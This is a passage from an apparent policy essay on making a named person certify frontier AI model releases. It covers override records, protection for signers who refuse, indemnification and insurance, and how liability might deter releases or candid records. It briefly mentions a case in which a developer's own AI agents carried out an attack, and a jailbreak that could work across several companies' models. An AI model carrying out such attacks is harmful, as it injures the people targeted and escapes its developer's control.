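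However, the company writes these statements and could assign every duty to the signer, so the regulator should be able to reject a statement that gives someone a duty without the power to carry it out. An officer responsible for "the safety of all released models" would need control over every change to them, and no company is likely to grant that. The officer could reasonably be responsible for the accuracy of the safety file.

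**Requiring overrides to be recorded and reported** protects the signer best when her objection later turns out to be right. Even if the law makes her refusal final, managers can get around it by appointing another signer, calling a release a test or launching after she has asked for more time. The rule should count all of these as overrides. The company would have to record her objection and the manager's reasons, tell the board at once and notify the regulator before the launch. Some objections will be mistaken, so an override should not in itself count as misconduct. The written record would also help managers who had good reasons.

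This remedy fails when the pressure comes before any formal objection. A chief executive who says over lunch that the launch cannot slip again has not overridden anyone. Forkner's unrecorded telephone call to the engineer shows how much can depend on such a conversation. A signer should therefore be able to add her own notes to the log on the same day, without anyone's permission. The notes would be only her account, but they would be more credible than an account written after a disaster.

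**Certificates from the people who supply the evidence** would cover gaps like the outdated document at Boeing. The engineer who describes a safeguard would certify that the description is current, and would have to correct it if the design changed before release. Without that duty, a statement that was true in March could mislead the signer in June.

Brown had given certificates of this kind to the SolarWinds executives who signed the company's filings. The judge dismissed the SEC's claims about the certificates as "logically unsustainable" because he had found that the risk warnings in the filings were not misleading. A court might likewise dismiss a claim over a false test result if the final safety report was acceptable as a whole. A drafter who wants to prevent this should make it a separate offence to knowingly give a false supporting certificate.

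Blame could then move down to a junior evaluator with even less power than the signer. Supporting certificates should therefore cover only facts about the person's own work and carry penalties only for statements the person knew were false. Evaluators should also be free to add reservations, such as "we had two days for a test that normally takes ten".

**A parallel signature by the chief executive** is useful only if it covers different facts from the expert's. A chief executive who signs the same safety statement will probably claim to have relied on the expert, which shifts the blame back to her. He should instead certify that the company gave her everything she asked for, that the file lists every objection, and that the company will release only the certified version. He controls all of this, so he could not plausibly blame her if any of it were untrue.

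At Uber, such a signature would have forced Kalanick to choose between disclosing the agreement with the hackers and signing a statement he might later have to defend. It would not have helped against Sullivan's lies to Khosrowshahi, who would have signed in good faith. A jury may also believe a chief executive who denies knowing what his subordinates did, as Richard Scrushy's acquittal over the HealthSouth accounts showed. The list of objections should therefore be attached to the certificate.

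The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already protects people in a comparable post. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports directly to the highest level of management and may not be dismissed or penalised for doing the job. A signer needs the same protection after refusing to sign, along with continued pay during a dispute, because a company can make someone's position unbearable without formally dismissing them.

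Going to court is too slow to be the main protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets employees of listed companies sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting fraud. In 2024, twelve years after UBS dismissed the analyst Trevor Murray, the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour and confirmed that such employees need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate. An AI rule should make the company show its reasons to the regulator before it removes a signer, or for a year after any refusal to sign. If the company owed her two years' salary in the meantime, a signer earning $555,000 could refuse without risking $1.11 million of income.

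A statute cannot fully protect a signer who refuses to certify a release, because there are few frontier developers and the others may hesitate to hire someone known for blocking a launch. Too much protection would keep an incompetent signer in place, so the company should be able to remove her for poor work if the regulator finds that her refusal was not the reason.

A company loses its main reason to create a scapegoat when a signature does not reduce its own liability. If a certificate helped the company in court, the company would gain from a signer who approved everything and took the blame when something went wrong. The statute should therefore bar a company from using the certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care, and from claiming that the signer acted alone when other staff had the same information.

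Settlements could still undo this rule. US prosecutors often treat companies more leniently if they identify the individuals responsible, and the signer is the easiest person to identify. A company seeking leniency should have to name everyone who knew of the problem or approved the release, including its senior executives. Large penalties on a company do not prevent scapegoating on their own. Boeing agreed to pay more than a billion dollars, and Forkner still went to trial alone.

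A company would still benefit from hiring a careful signer if the signature could not reduce its liability. It would gain the right to release the model, and a careful signer should also prevent some of the harm the company would otherwise have to pay for.

### A named person or a committee

Defenders of a single named signer accept that the arrangement will sometimes be unfair but consider a committee worse, because each member can assume that the others have checked. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine as an example. The technicians avoided becoming scapegoats, but so many programmers and managers had contributed to the machine that it was hard to identify who had made the mistakes and hold them responsible.

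BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) concludes that having a named person in control provides clarity, consistency and direction, but it finds little evidence that any one arrangement works better than the others or is best at preventing failures. The report provides only modest support for a signing rule at developers, because it is mostly about companies that use AI and because BSI, the British standards body, sells training and standards for AI governance.

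The better argument for a named person is that someone who expects to answer for a file has a reason, before the release, to read it and ask why a test is missing. This benefit remains even if an investigator later blames the wrong person, and a court can correct that mistake, as the jury did when it acquitted Forkner. But he had spent months under indictment by then, and his acquittal did not lead prosecutors to anyone else at Boeing.

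The benefit also depends on the signer's power. A named person with access and a veto is better than a committee because she can find a problem and stop the release. Without access and a veto, she is probably worse than a committee. She cannot prevent the harm and, unlike a committee, she gives the company an individual to blame, which makes it easier for investigators to stop looking.

If a legislature cannot secure those powers for a signer, it should instead choose a committee whose members vote by name, with each vote and its reasons on file. The members would then have an incentive to read the evidence, and an investigator could see who had been warned. Members could still leave the reading to one another, but no single employee would have to take the blame for a decision the whole committee made.

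## Arranging insurance and indemnification

Timothy Brown of SolarWinds spent two years as a defendant before the SEC dropped its case. A signer in his position would need lawyers throughout. Her employer could pay the legal fees and any damages or fines, which is called indemnification, or an insurer could pay them. A legislature that wants the signer to pay a penalty herself therefore has to decide what employers and insurers may cover.

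### What the company may pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation law lets a company pay the legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements of a director, officer, employee or agent in a case brought by an outsider, including a prosecution. The person must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served, or at least did not oppose, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction alone does not show that the person failed these tests, so a company could sometimes reimburse an executive convicted because of his position.

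If the company sues the person, or shareholders sue on its behalf, the company may pay only the person's legal costs, not damages. If the court finds the person liable to the company, the company may pay those costs only with the court's permission.

Most of these payments are optional, and the company must pay only the legal costs of directors and certain officers who win their cases. Skadden (2021) notes that a 2020 amendment narrowed the group of officers. It now covers holders of listed posts, such as the chief executive, finance chief and chief legal officer, the highest-paid executives named in securities filings, and anyone who has agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose. The listed posts do not include chief technology officer or head of safety.

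Companies can choose to protect other employees too, as Reed Smith's *Indemnification and advancement* (2020) explains. A signer should have that protection written into her contract, because a company whose launch she blocked may later be unwilling to offer it. The contract should require the company to pay her legal bills as they arrive, subject to repayment if she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. Delaware's Court of Chancery can enforce such a promise in a quick, summary procedure.

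British financial regulation is much stricter about fines. Under GEN 6 of the FCA Handbook, a firm may not pay an FCA penalty for a present or former employee, director or partner, or arrange or claim on insurance that would cover any part of it. The rule is meant to make the person fined pay the penalty personally. Firms may still insure the cost of defending an FCA case.

The regulator did not find that Carlos Abarca had acted dishonestly or recklessly, so a company under Delaware's rules could probably have repaid his whole fine of £81,620. The FCA's ban covers only its own fines, so an AI statute would need to ban companies from paying fines imposed by its own regulator, and it should also stop them from reimbursing the signer through next year's bonus. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has suitable wording, which bars a company from paying an individual's fine for foreign bribery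 "directly or indirectly".

| Cost to the signer | May a Delaware company pay it? | Can an insurer pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | Yes, if she acted in good faith; it must pay if she is a director or listed officer and wins | Yes, and the FCA allows this too |
| Civil damages and settlements | Yes in outsiders' suits, if she acted in good faith; no in suits by or for the company | Usually, unless a court finds deliberate wrongdoing |
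| Regulatory fines | Yes, if she acted in good faith; the FCA forbids it for its own fines | Often, where the law allows; the FCA forbids it for its own fines |
| Criminal penalties | Fines only, and only if she had no reasonable cause to think she was breaking the law | Usually not, after a conviction for a deliberate offence |

Neither a company nor an insurer can serve a prison sentence for her.

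### Directors' and officers' insurance

Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to protect their leaders against claims about how they do their jobs. The standard policy has three parts. Side A pays the individual when the company cannot or does not indemnify them, Side B repays the company when it does indemnify them, and Side C covers claims against the company itself. Large, financially strong companies sometimes skip Sides B and C and pay those losses themselves, according to Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss*. Side A matters most to a signer because it still pays if the company goes bankrupt.

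Directors and officers (D&O) policies typically cover legal costs, damages, and civil fines and penalties, according to Insurance Times' *Many senior leaders could find that they are not covered*. They usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion often applies only after a court has reached a final judgment. Under such a policy, the insurer would pay to defend a signer accused of knowingly certifying a false report, but she could lose her cover if convicted.

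The same article reports a survey by the insurer QBE in which only 35% of 500 British decision-makers thought they had adequate D&O cover. That figure deserves some caution because QBE sells this insurance. The people insured also often share one limit, which the article rightly treats as a problem. Suppose a policy pays up to $100 million and a disaster leads to claims against 20 people. If each spends $2 million on lawyers and the policy counts those costs towards the limit, as most do, $40 million is gone before anyone settles. A signer can ask for a separate limit that only she can use.

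The company's directors and officers (D&O) policy may not cover the signer at all. These policies typically insure directors and formally appointed officers, and often cover other employees only in securities cases or when someone sues them alongside a director. The simplest solution is for the company to have the insurer name her position in the policy.

Timing can cause another gap in coverage. D&O policies renew every year and cover claims made during the policy period, as NEDonBoard's *D&O insurance* explains. If an officer signs a certificate in 2027 and someone sues her in 2031, she needs coverage under the 2031 policy, and by then she may have left or the insurer may have excluded AI. Her contract should require the company to keep her insured for several years after she leaves.

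### How Qualified Persons are insured

The nearest existing product is insurance for Qualified Persons, who certify medicines. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025) advises all Qualified Persons in Britain to carry adequate professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that a professional did the work badly. The Royal Society of Chemistry (2022) recommends it for consultants and leaves other Qualified Persons to decide whether they need it. This distinction makes sense because a consultant may work for several small manufacturers and cannot assume that any of them has insured her.

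In Germany, the employer's insurance normally covers the Qualified Person's personal liability. *Personal Liability of the Qualified Person and Possibilities for Insurance*, which draws on an article by Heinz Lomen, recommends that the company's business insurance include this cover, and that the employer and the Qualified Person discuss it before the job starts. An employer that has paid for a mistake can recover money from the Qualified Person only if he or she was at least moderately negligent. For moderate negligence, they share the cost. Lomen's article suggests limiting the remaining risk through the employment contract.

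An AI company could easily copy these terms, but finding an insurer to cover them would be harder. Insurers can use decades of recalls and claims to estimate how often a batch certificate turns out to be wrong, but they have no such record for model releases.

### What insurers would cover in 2026

Most of the change in 2026 came from general liability insurance, which covers a company when its business injures people or damages property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many insurers use. It filed new optional exclusions for generative AI in many US states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

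*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) lists three AI exclusion forms. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. This form defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, a definition that fits every frontier model.

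General liability policies normally protect a company's officers and employees as well as the company, and D&O policies normally exclude injury and property damage because general liability insurance covers those losses. If a company's insurer adds the broad exclusion, a signer sued by victims of a cyberattack could be uninsured under both policies and depend entirely on the company's promise to pay.

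Insurers can choose whether to use the forms. Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how many would. Some had already written their own exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Berkley had drafted an exclusion for D&O policies, which would affect signers directly.

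Insurers have also begun to offer policies specifically for AI, but the early ones are better suited to companies that use AI than to those that develop frontier models. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that the start-up Armilla had developed one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer can price that risk because it knows the tool's initial performance and can measure any decline.

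Frontier developers have bought some insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only half the damage in the earlier example of a power-grid attack. Outside evaluators would need less insurance if the FRONTIER Act passed, because it would leave licensed verifiers liable mainly for wilful misconduct, which insurers usually exclude.

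Fenwick compares these changes with the history of cyber insurance. Insurers first found that their general policies covered hacking, then excluded it, and later sold separate coverage for it. AI insurance may develop the same way, but cyber insurers had many medium-sized claims to learn from.

A company that cannot buy enough cover can set up a captive, an insurance company it owns. Delaware has expressly allowed captives to provide directors' and officers' (D&O) cover since February 2022, when the D&O market was especially difficult for technology companies, according to Cooley's *Delaware Expands Use of Directors and Officers Captive Insurance* (2022). The captive must exclude deliberate crime, fraud and knowing violations of law once a final judgment has established them, and it may not hold one insured person's conduct against another. It can pay some losses that the company could not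 legally pay itself, such as a settlement in a shareholders' suit. A ban on paying signers' fines should therefore mention captives.

### Pricing a signer's risk

If an insurer thinks a signer has a 0.5% chance each year of facing a $200 million claim, the average cost is $1 million a year, which insurers call the pure premium. The insurer then adds a loading for expenses, profit and the capital it must hold in reserve. With a loading of 40%, the policy costs $1.4 million a year, about two and a half times the $555,000 salary in the earlier examples. The company would have to buy the policy, but a frontier developer could easily afford it.

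The calculation needs a reliable probability. The two experts in the earlier example put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and 5%. If those were the yearly chances of a claim, the pure premium would be $200,000 or $10 million. Claims data would not narrow that range quickly. An insurer that covered twelve developers for ten years without a claim would have 120 policy-years of data, and by the rule of three the true yearly rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Supporting a figure of 0.5% would take 600 claim-free policy-years, or 50 years with twelve customers, and the models would have changed completely by then.

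Insurers also rely on claims arriving separately. If the twelve developers' risks were independent, $400 million in reserves would pay every claim in all but about one year in 38,000. But one jailbreak might work on several companies' models, or software they all use might have a flaw. If all twelve claims came together, the insurer would owe $2.4 billion, or 200 years of pure premiums at $12 million a year. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs six times the reserves if the claims come together.

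Policy limits are also tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. A $200 million policy would cover 0.02% of a $1 trillion loss. It could protect the signer, but it would do almost nothing for the victims, who could not collect much from her personally either.

### How much cover to allow

Full cover would protect careful signers but remove most of the financial reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the risk of a two-year ban gave a careless signer an expected loss of $142,000. If her employer made up her lost pay during a ban, the expected loss would fall to zero, while refusing to sign would still cost her $100,000 in shares. The FCA's rule would not prevent this, because it applies only to financial penalties. An AI rule should forbid payment for time spent under a ban but still require payment to a signer who has lost her job for refusing to sign.

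Without insurance or indemnification, an innocent signer could lose most of her savings to legal costs. If she has a 2% chance each year of an investigation that costs $3 million to defend, she would need about $60,000 a year just to offset the expected cost, and few people would accept the post on those terms.

Covering only signers' legal costs, as the FCA allows, is the easiest compromise to defend. Innocent and guilty people both need lawyers, so making signers pay for their own does little to deter misconduct. A signer should have to repay the money if a court finds that she lied. But a $10 million civil judgment would still ruin her, so this compromise also needs a limit on who can sue her. The statute could let victims sue only the company unless the signer knew her statement was false.

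*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a broader shield. Developers that volunteered for oversight by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If a legislature extended this protection to signers, they would need less insurance. But some victims would lose their claim against the company, which has far more money than the signer, and the shield would not cover a case like Hugging Face, where the developer's own agents carried out the attack.

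When a German public company insures its management board, each member must pay at least 10% of any damage. The company can cap a member's share, but at no less than one and a half times fixed annual pay. At the 10% minimum, the signer would pay $200,000 of a $2 million loss. Her share of a $10 million loss would be $1 million, but the company could cap it at $832,500, based on her salary of $555,000. German executives can buy personal insurance for their share, so a similar AI rule would have to forbid such insurance to make the signer bear her share.

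A cap tied to pay could also apply to fines. If the maximum fine for failing to take reasonable steps were one year's salary, and neither the company nor an insurer covered it, a careless signer with a 20% chance of detection would expect to lose $111,000. That is slightly more than she would lose by refusing to sign. Under the formula the PRA applied to Abarca, the expected loss would be less than $17,000. The cap should count shares as pay, or companies could lower it by paying small salaries and large amounts of equity. It should not protect a signer who knowingly lied.

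Insurers could also inspect the evidence before agreeing to cover a release. Research by Decker and Rauhut, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, as well as on whether they meet the minimum rules. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot yet do this for frontier AI because they have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk, and that independent verification would let a market develop. The argument is persuasive for factual matters. For example, an insurer could refuse cover until a verifier confirmed that the company had isolated its test environments and was reviewing its logs. But an outside report would not necessarily give the insurer a probability it could use to set a premium, since even METR could not produce a robust time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6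 Sol.

An insurer would also inspect only as much as its own potential loss justified. If better checks cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, an insurer with a $200 million policy would save $1 million a year on average, so it would not spend more than that on them. If the catastrophe caused $1 trillion in damage, the same checks would save everyone else about $5 billion a year on average. Regulators would therefore still have to set the minimum amount of testing.

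## Estimating how far liability would deter useful releases and candid records

A signer, like an insurer, would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, but she would also receive only a small part of the benefit of a release. Liability can therefore lead her to approve a release that harms the public on balance, or to refuse one that would benefit it.

Certification is supposed to stop or delay some releases. Deterrence is excessive only when refusing, delaying or staying silent protects the signer without making anyone else safer.

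### When a signer says yes

Suppose a release would bring the public $2 billion of benefits but could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The release is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is below 2%, because the expected harm is then less than the benefit.

The signer makes the comparison Becker described, and approves the release if her personal gain exceeds the probability of disaster times her personal loss. Her gain might be a bonus, a rise in the value of her shares or avoiding conflict with the chief executive. Her loss, measured in money, includes lost earnings, disgrace and possibly prison.

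| Gain from approving | Loss after a disaster | Highest risk she accepts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | 0% | Refuses everything |
| $200,000 | $20 million | 1% | Refuses some worthwhile releases |
| $400,000 | $20 million | 2% | Matches the public interest |
| $5 million in shares | $20 million | 25% | Approves very dangerous releases |

The same law makes one signer too cautious and another far too bold, depending on their pay. If the chance of loss is 2%, deterring the signer with $5 million in shares would take a loss of $250 million. A drafter can much more easily limit what a signer gains from a launch than impose a loss that large. But a signer who gains nothing from approving has no selfish reason to sign, so she needs some other reason not to refuse every release.

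Mistakenly approving a release can cost more than mistakenly refusing one. If a signer refuses a release with a 1.5% risk, the public loses $2 billion of benefits to avoid $1.5 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $500 million. If she approves one with a 10% risk, the net loss is $8 billion, the same as 16 such refusals. Mistaken refusals could still do more damage overall if they were much more common.

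The 2% figure is also open to dispute. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the public's limit falls to 1%, and the signer who seemed too cautious is exactly right. If the model is never released, nobody can settle afterwards whether the signer was too cautious, because nobody will have seen what the model would have done.

The table assumes that the signer pays whenever a disaster follows. Under a fault standard, a careful signer pays only if investigators wrongly blame her. If they did so after one disaster in ten, her expected loss would fall to a tenth, and the signer with $200,000 to gain would accept a risk of up to 10%. This would remove most of the excess caution, but also most of her selfish reason to refuse a release with a 5% risk. The check on her would then have to come from her own records. If she had written down a 5% risk, she could not honestly certify that $2 billion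 of benefits outweighed $5 billion of expected harm.

### Models delayed or withheld

A model that finds software flaws helps both hospitals defending their networks and criminals attacking them. If the signer approves its release and criminals use it, reporters will find her name, but if she refuses and a hospital suffers an attack that the model could have prevented, nobody will trace the damage to her. The same imbalance applies to a model that speeds up drug research, because the patients who would have benefited never learn that she refused to sign.

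Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, looked for this kind of caution after the 2002 Act. They compared listed US companies with British and Canadian ones from 1994 to 2006, leaving out foreign companies also listed in the United States. After the Act, the US companies invested less in equipment and research than the others, held more cash, and had share prices that became less volatile. The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, and frontier developers are usually both.

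The signature's effect is again hard to isolate because the study's explanation centres on section 404, which requires companies to assess their internal controls. The study also acknowledges that some other change specific to the United States could have had the same effect. *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, a published discussion of the paper, praises the analysis but advises caution about this kind of evidence. The results also don't show whether the abandoned investments were good ones, and after Enron, Congress wanted some companies to take fewer risks.

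Medicine provides a cleaner comparison. The US military has some patients who can sue and similar patients who cannot, which is rare, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but family members treated there can, and so can personnel treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups, using base hospital closures that moved patients into civilian care. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

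If liability added 5% to a twelve-week safety evaluation, the launch would slip by about four days. For a model that brings $2 billion of benefits over a year, that delay would cost about $22 million, far less than the $500 million lost through one mistaken refusal. Liability pushes doctors towards more tests because patients can sue them for doing too little, but nobody could sue a signer for refusing a release, so liability would push her towards refusing.

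Doctors who avoid difficult patients are a closer parallel. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* describes a May 2003 survey by David Studdert and colleagues of Pennsylvania doctors in six such specialties. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reports that nine in ten of the 824 respondents said they practised defensive medicine, which includes avoiding patients with complex problems. The insurance market was volatile when the doctors answered, and few people can say reliably what they would have done without the fear of a lawsuit. The survey is good evidence that the fear was widespread, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many patients the doctors turned away.

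Fear of liability is also poorly matched to the actual risk. *Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) estimates that defensive practice probably accounts for only 2.8% of health spending. It also finds that doctors overestimate their own legal risk, and that their worries rarely track how strict their state's law is. A signer who wrongly believed she could lose $40 million instead of $20 million would refuse to sign at a 0.5% chance of loss instead of 1%. In British banking, half the firms in the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey thought the Senior Managers Regime had made the industry more averse to risk, and some blamed unclear expectations about documentation. Published examples of what a regulator will and will not punish might therefore reduce excess caution with fewer drawbacks than lowering penalties.

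Some releases will be delayed even without a signing rule. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Only delay beyond what the government and the companies would have imposed anyway counts against the signing rule.

### Fewer warnings and narrower tests

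Suppose an evaluator proposes testing whether a model can help an amateur grow a pathogen, and the test has a 10% chance of an alarming result. Under a knowledge standard, the signer can plead ignorance if she skips the test. If she runs it, she has a 10% chance of having to refuse the release and give up $200,000, so the test costs her $20,000 on average. She could also approve a weaker version that lasts one hour instead of a week and leaves out laboratory software, and still list it in the file.

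Staff may also stop putting doubts in writing. Prosecutors used Mark Forkner's private message to a colleague against him at trial, and an evaluator who knew this might prefer to raise a worry in person.

In a survey of 400 IT decision-makers in the United States and Britain for the security company BlackFog, 34% saw the trend towards prosecutions as a "no-win" for security leaders, who could suffer inside the company for reporting failings and face prosecution for not reporting them (BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability*). *Cyber Insights 2026* (Townsend, 2026) quotes a SolarWinds spokesperson on the "potential chilling effect" on security leaders of the case against the company, though a former defendant has an obvious interest in that view. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* finds that liability is influencing how security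 chiefs document risks and talk to their boards, but does not establish that they write less.

Most of the evidence from banking and medicine points to more paperwork. Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services*. Some had seen clearer documentation of decisions, and some described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk. In a survey of banks for the trade body UK Finance (*SMCR*), some respondents complained that the regime encouraged banks to focus on recording decisions instead of on culture. Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 interview-based and similar studies of clinicians in *Defensive healthcare practice* and found that fear of complaints affected documentation as well as diagnosis and treatment.

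The difference probably comes from the fault standard. A British senior manager must have taken reasonable steps, and a written record helps to prove it, whereas under a pure knowledge standard the same record would help the prosecution. But a detailed record may not be candid, since it can list every meeting and omit the doubts people expressed there. None of these surveys measured candour.

Too many warnings can be as bad as too few, because a signer who receives 300 before a launch could easily miss the one about a broken filter. Six months into the British regime, bank employees were raising many concerns to protect themselves, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability*. That early rush may have passed, since 93% of firms later told the Prudential Regulation Authority that they took decisions at the right level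 of seniority.

### Qualified people declining the post

The fear that liability would deter people from taking senior posts was common in British finance before the industry had much experience of the rules. In 2017 the consultancy Bovill surveyed senior managers in Britain, the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore. Financial Reporter's *Senior managers say new regulation creates competition and leadership barriers*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 44% expected difficulty attracting good candidates. But half of Bovill's respondents called the level of scrutiny "correct", according to Motor Finance Online.

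In practice, the effect on recruitment was milder. Of the 120 firms that responded to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 83% said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. The exceptions mostly involved broad jobs, such as head of operations and chief risk officer, and a few firms had found fewer candidates for non-executive directorships. Hickman and Brener's interviewees likewise saw little general effect on recruitment and did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". The abstract of their journal article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), does, however, list recruitment and retention among the concerns they heard.

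The drop in approved staff during the regime's first months is a misleading measure of deterrence, because the reform deliberately reduced the number of people who needed approval. Pinsent Masons cites a trade publication's report that 35,000 people, about a fifth of the total, left the official register in that period. At the firms it supervises, the Prudential Regulation Authority went from nearly 14,800 approved people to about 7,850 senior posts.

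Splunk's *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026) found that 78% of 650 security chiefs were concerned about their own liability, up from 56% a year earlier. ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* links such fears to the case against Tim Brown and to Joe Sullivan's sentence, which included probation and a $50,000 fine. In BlackFog's survey, 70% of respondents said stories like these had lowered their opinion of the job, but only 15% expected them to deter IT professionals from taking it. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of security chiefs said their organisations had taken steps to protect them from personal liability (BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns*).

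Splunk, BlackFog and Proofpoint all sell security products, and surveys of people in a job miss those who have already left it. Still, in both the finance and security results, people complain about liability much more often than they refuse the work.

A small profession would have fewer people to spare. By the earlier estimate, twelve developers would need about 120 qualified people, including deputies. If 130 people in the world were qualified and 20 declined, the developers would be ten short. Hickman and Brener also report long approval times for candidates from less regulated industries, and nearly every AI signer would come from one. British firms may fill an unforeseen vacancy for up to 12 weeks with someone who has not been approved. Under the same rule, a developer that announced three models a month could launch nine with an unvetted signer, so an AI rule should require a deputy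 who already has approval.

### Release through another country or company

A company whose signer refuses could launch first in a country with no signing rule, or license the model to an affiliate there. The harm could still reach people at home, since cyberattacks can cross borders. Other fields offer little evidence on how often companies would move a release abroad in this way. In a Bovill survey, 36% of respondents thought the British regime made the country more attractive to business, but such attitudes are weak evidence of where companies will go. Ireland and Australia have since adopted similar rules for finance, which leaves financial firms fewer places to avoid them.

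A rule can reduce the incentive by applying to any model a company offers to customers in the country, wherever it trained the model, and by counting a launch through an affiliate as the company's own. It would have little effect on weights that a foreign developer has published.

The burden could also shift domestic business from small developers to large ones. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the staff for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. At the earlier estimate of ten qualified people per developer, paying each $555,000 would cost $5.55 million a year. That would be a small expense for the largest developers but more than a quarter of a $20 million budget. Sharing outside specialists would reduce this cost. Exempting small companies would reduce it further, but would let a large developer avoid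 certification by releasing through a small partner.

### Paper compliance

A signer can protect herself by collecting documents instead of looking for dangers. The British Certification Regime for staff below the top level shows how this happens. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* reports that firms with many certified staff had to carry out thousands of assessments every year, and that several respondents to the Treasury's consultation thought the certificate had become a formality. Many of the 58 respondents were firms that wanted less regulation, but a minority defended the scheme for reinforcing accountability below senior level.

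A release certificate would need fewer signatures, so it should be less prone to this, but the BlackFog survey suggests the problem could take another form. While 41% of respondents thought the threat of liability had made boards take security more seriously, only 10% had received more money as a result. A signer in that position would have a more concerned board but no more testers. An inspector could compare the signer's evaluation budget before and after the rule, and ask how often she had requested a test that was not on the standard list.

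### The case that exposure improves judgment

Tsetis believes that personal exposure discourages paper compliance. He writes that at Nutrafol he had a checklist of what to test, but exposure made him worry about what was not on it. His teams looked for risks early, he heard bad news before managers could soften it, and he was willing to slow down or refuse when money was at stake. The responsibility kept him awake at night, but he thinks it helped the business by earning consumers' trust.

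This is credible testimony about a motive that the simple model leaves out. As a founder, he presumably had far more to gain from sales than a salaried signer would, so the model predicts that he would have accepted large risks, but he remembers doing the opposite. However, he is one successful founder describing his own conduct, with no comparison company, and executives who hid problems because of their liability are unlikely to write articles about it. A supplement company can also learn from customers' complaints before many people are seriously harmed, while a frontier developer might get no such warning.

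Others in regulated jobs agree with him in part. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey, 83% of senior managers reported improvements in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. The trade bodies AFME and UK Finance (2023) told the regulators that senior managers thought more about doing the right thing, and being able to prove it, than about punishment. Both groups had reasons to please a regulator, but the trade bodies also wanted lighter rules, which gave them a reason to emphasise fear of punishment.

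### Testing four remedies

The first remedy is to deny signers the defence of ignorance where they skipped a test. In the pathogen example, skipping the test saved the signer $20,000 on average. With the 20% chance of detection assumed in the section on penalties, any penalty above $100,000 would make skipping it more expensive on average than running it. A regulator could define which tests count by publishing a minimum list and adding any test that an evaluator requested in writing and the company refused without giving reasons. A test run without the tools or time that the list specifies should count as skipped.

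A related idea is to protect any signer who completes the list from liability. Katz notes that similar safe harbours have been considered for doctors who follow guidelines. For AI, this would reward signers for stopping at the end of the list, a habit that Tsetis says exposure to liability ended. Completing the list should count in a signer's favour but should not by itself rule out liability.

The second remedy is a law that would prevent investigators from using a warning or a note of doubt to punish the person who recorded it promptly and honestly. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although the protection excludes crimes and accidents.

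The protection has to cover the record but not the conduct it describes. If an engineer writes that a filter fails on one request in ten, the note should not count against him, but a signer who read it and released the model anyway must still be liable for doing so. Otherwise a signer could escape liability for a danger by writing it down and then ignoring it. Victims should also still be able to use the record against the company, or they would lose their best evidence. That would leave company lawyers with a reason to discourage frank writing, so the rule should penalize any instruction to keep safety concerns out of the file.

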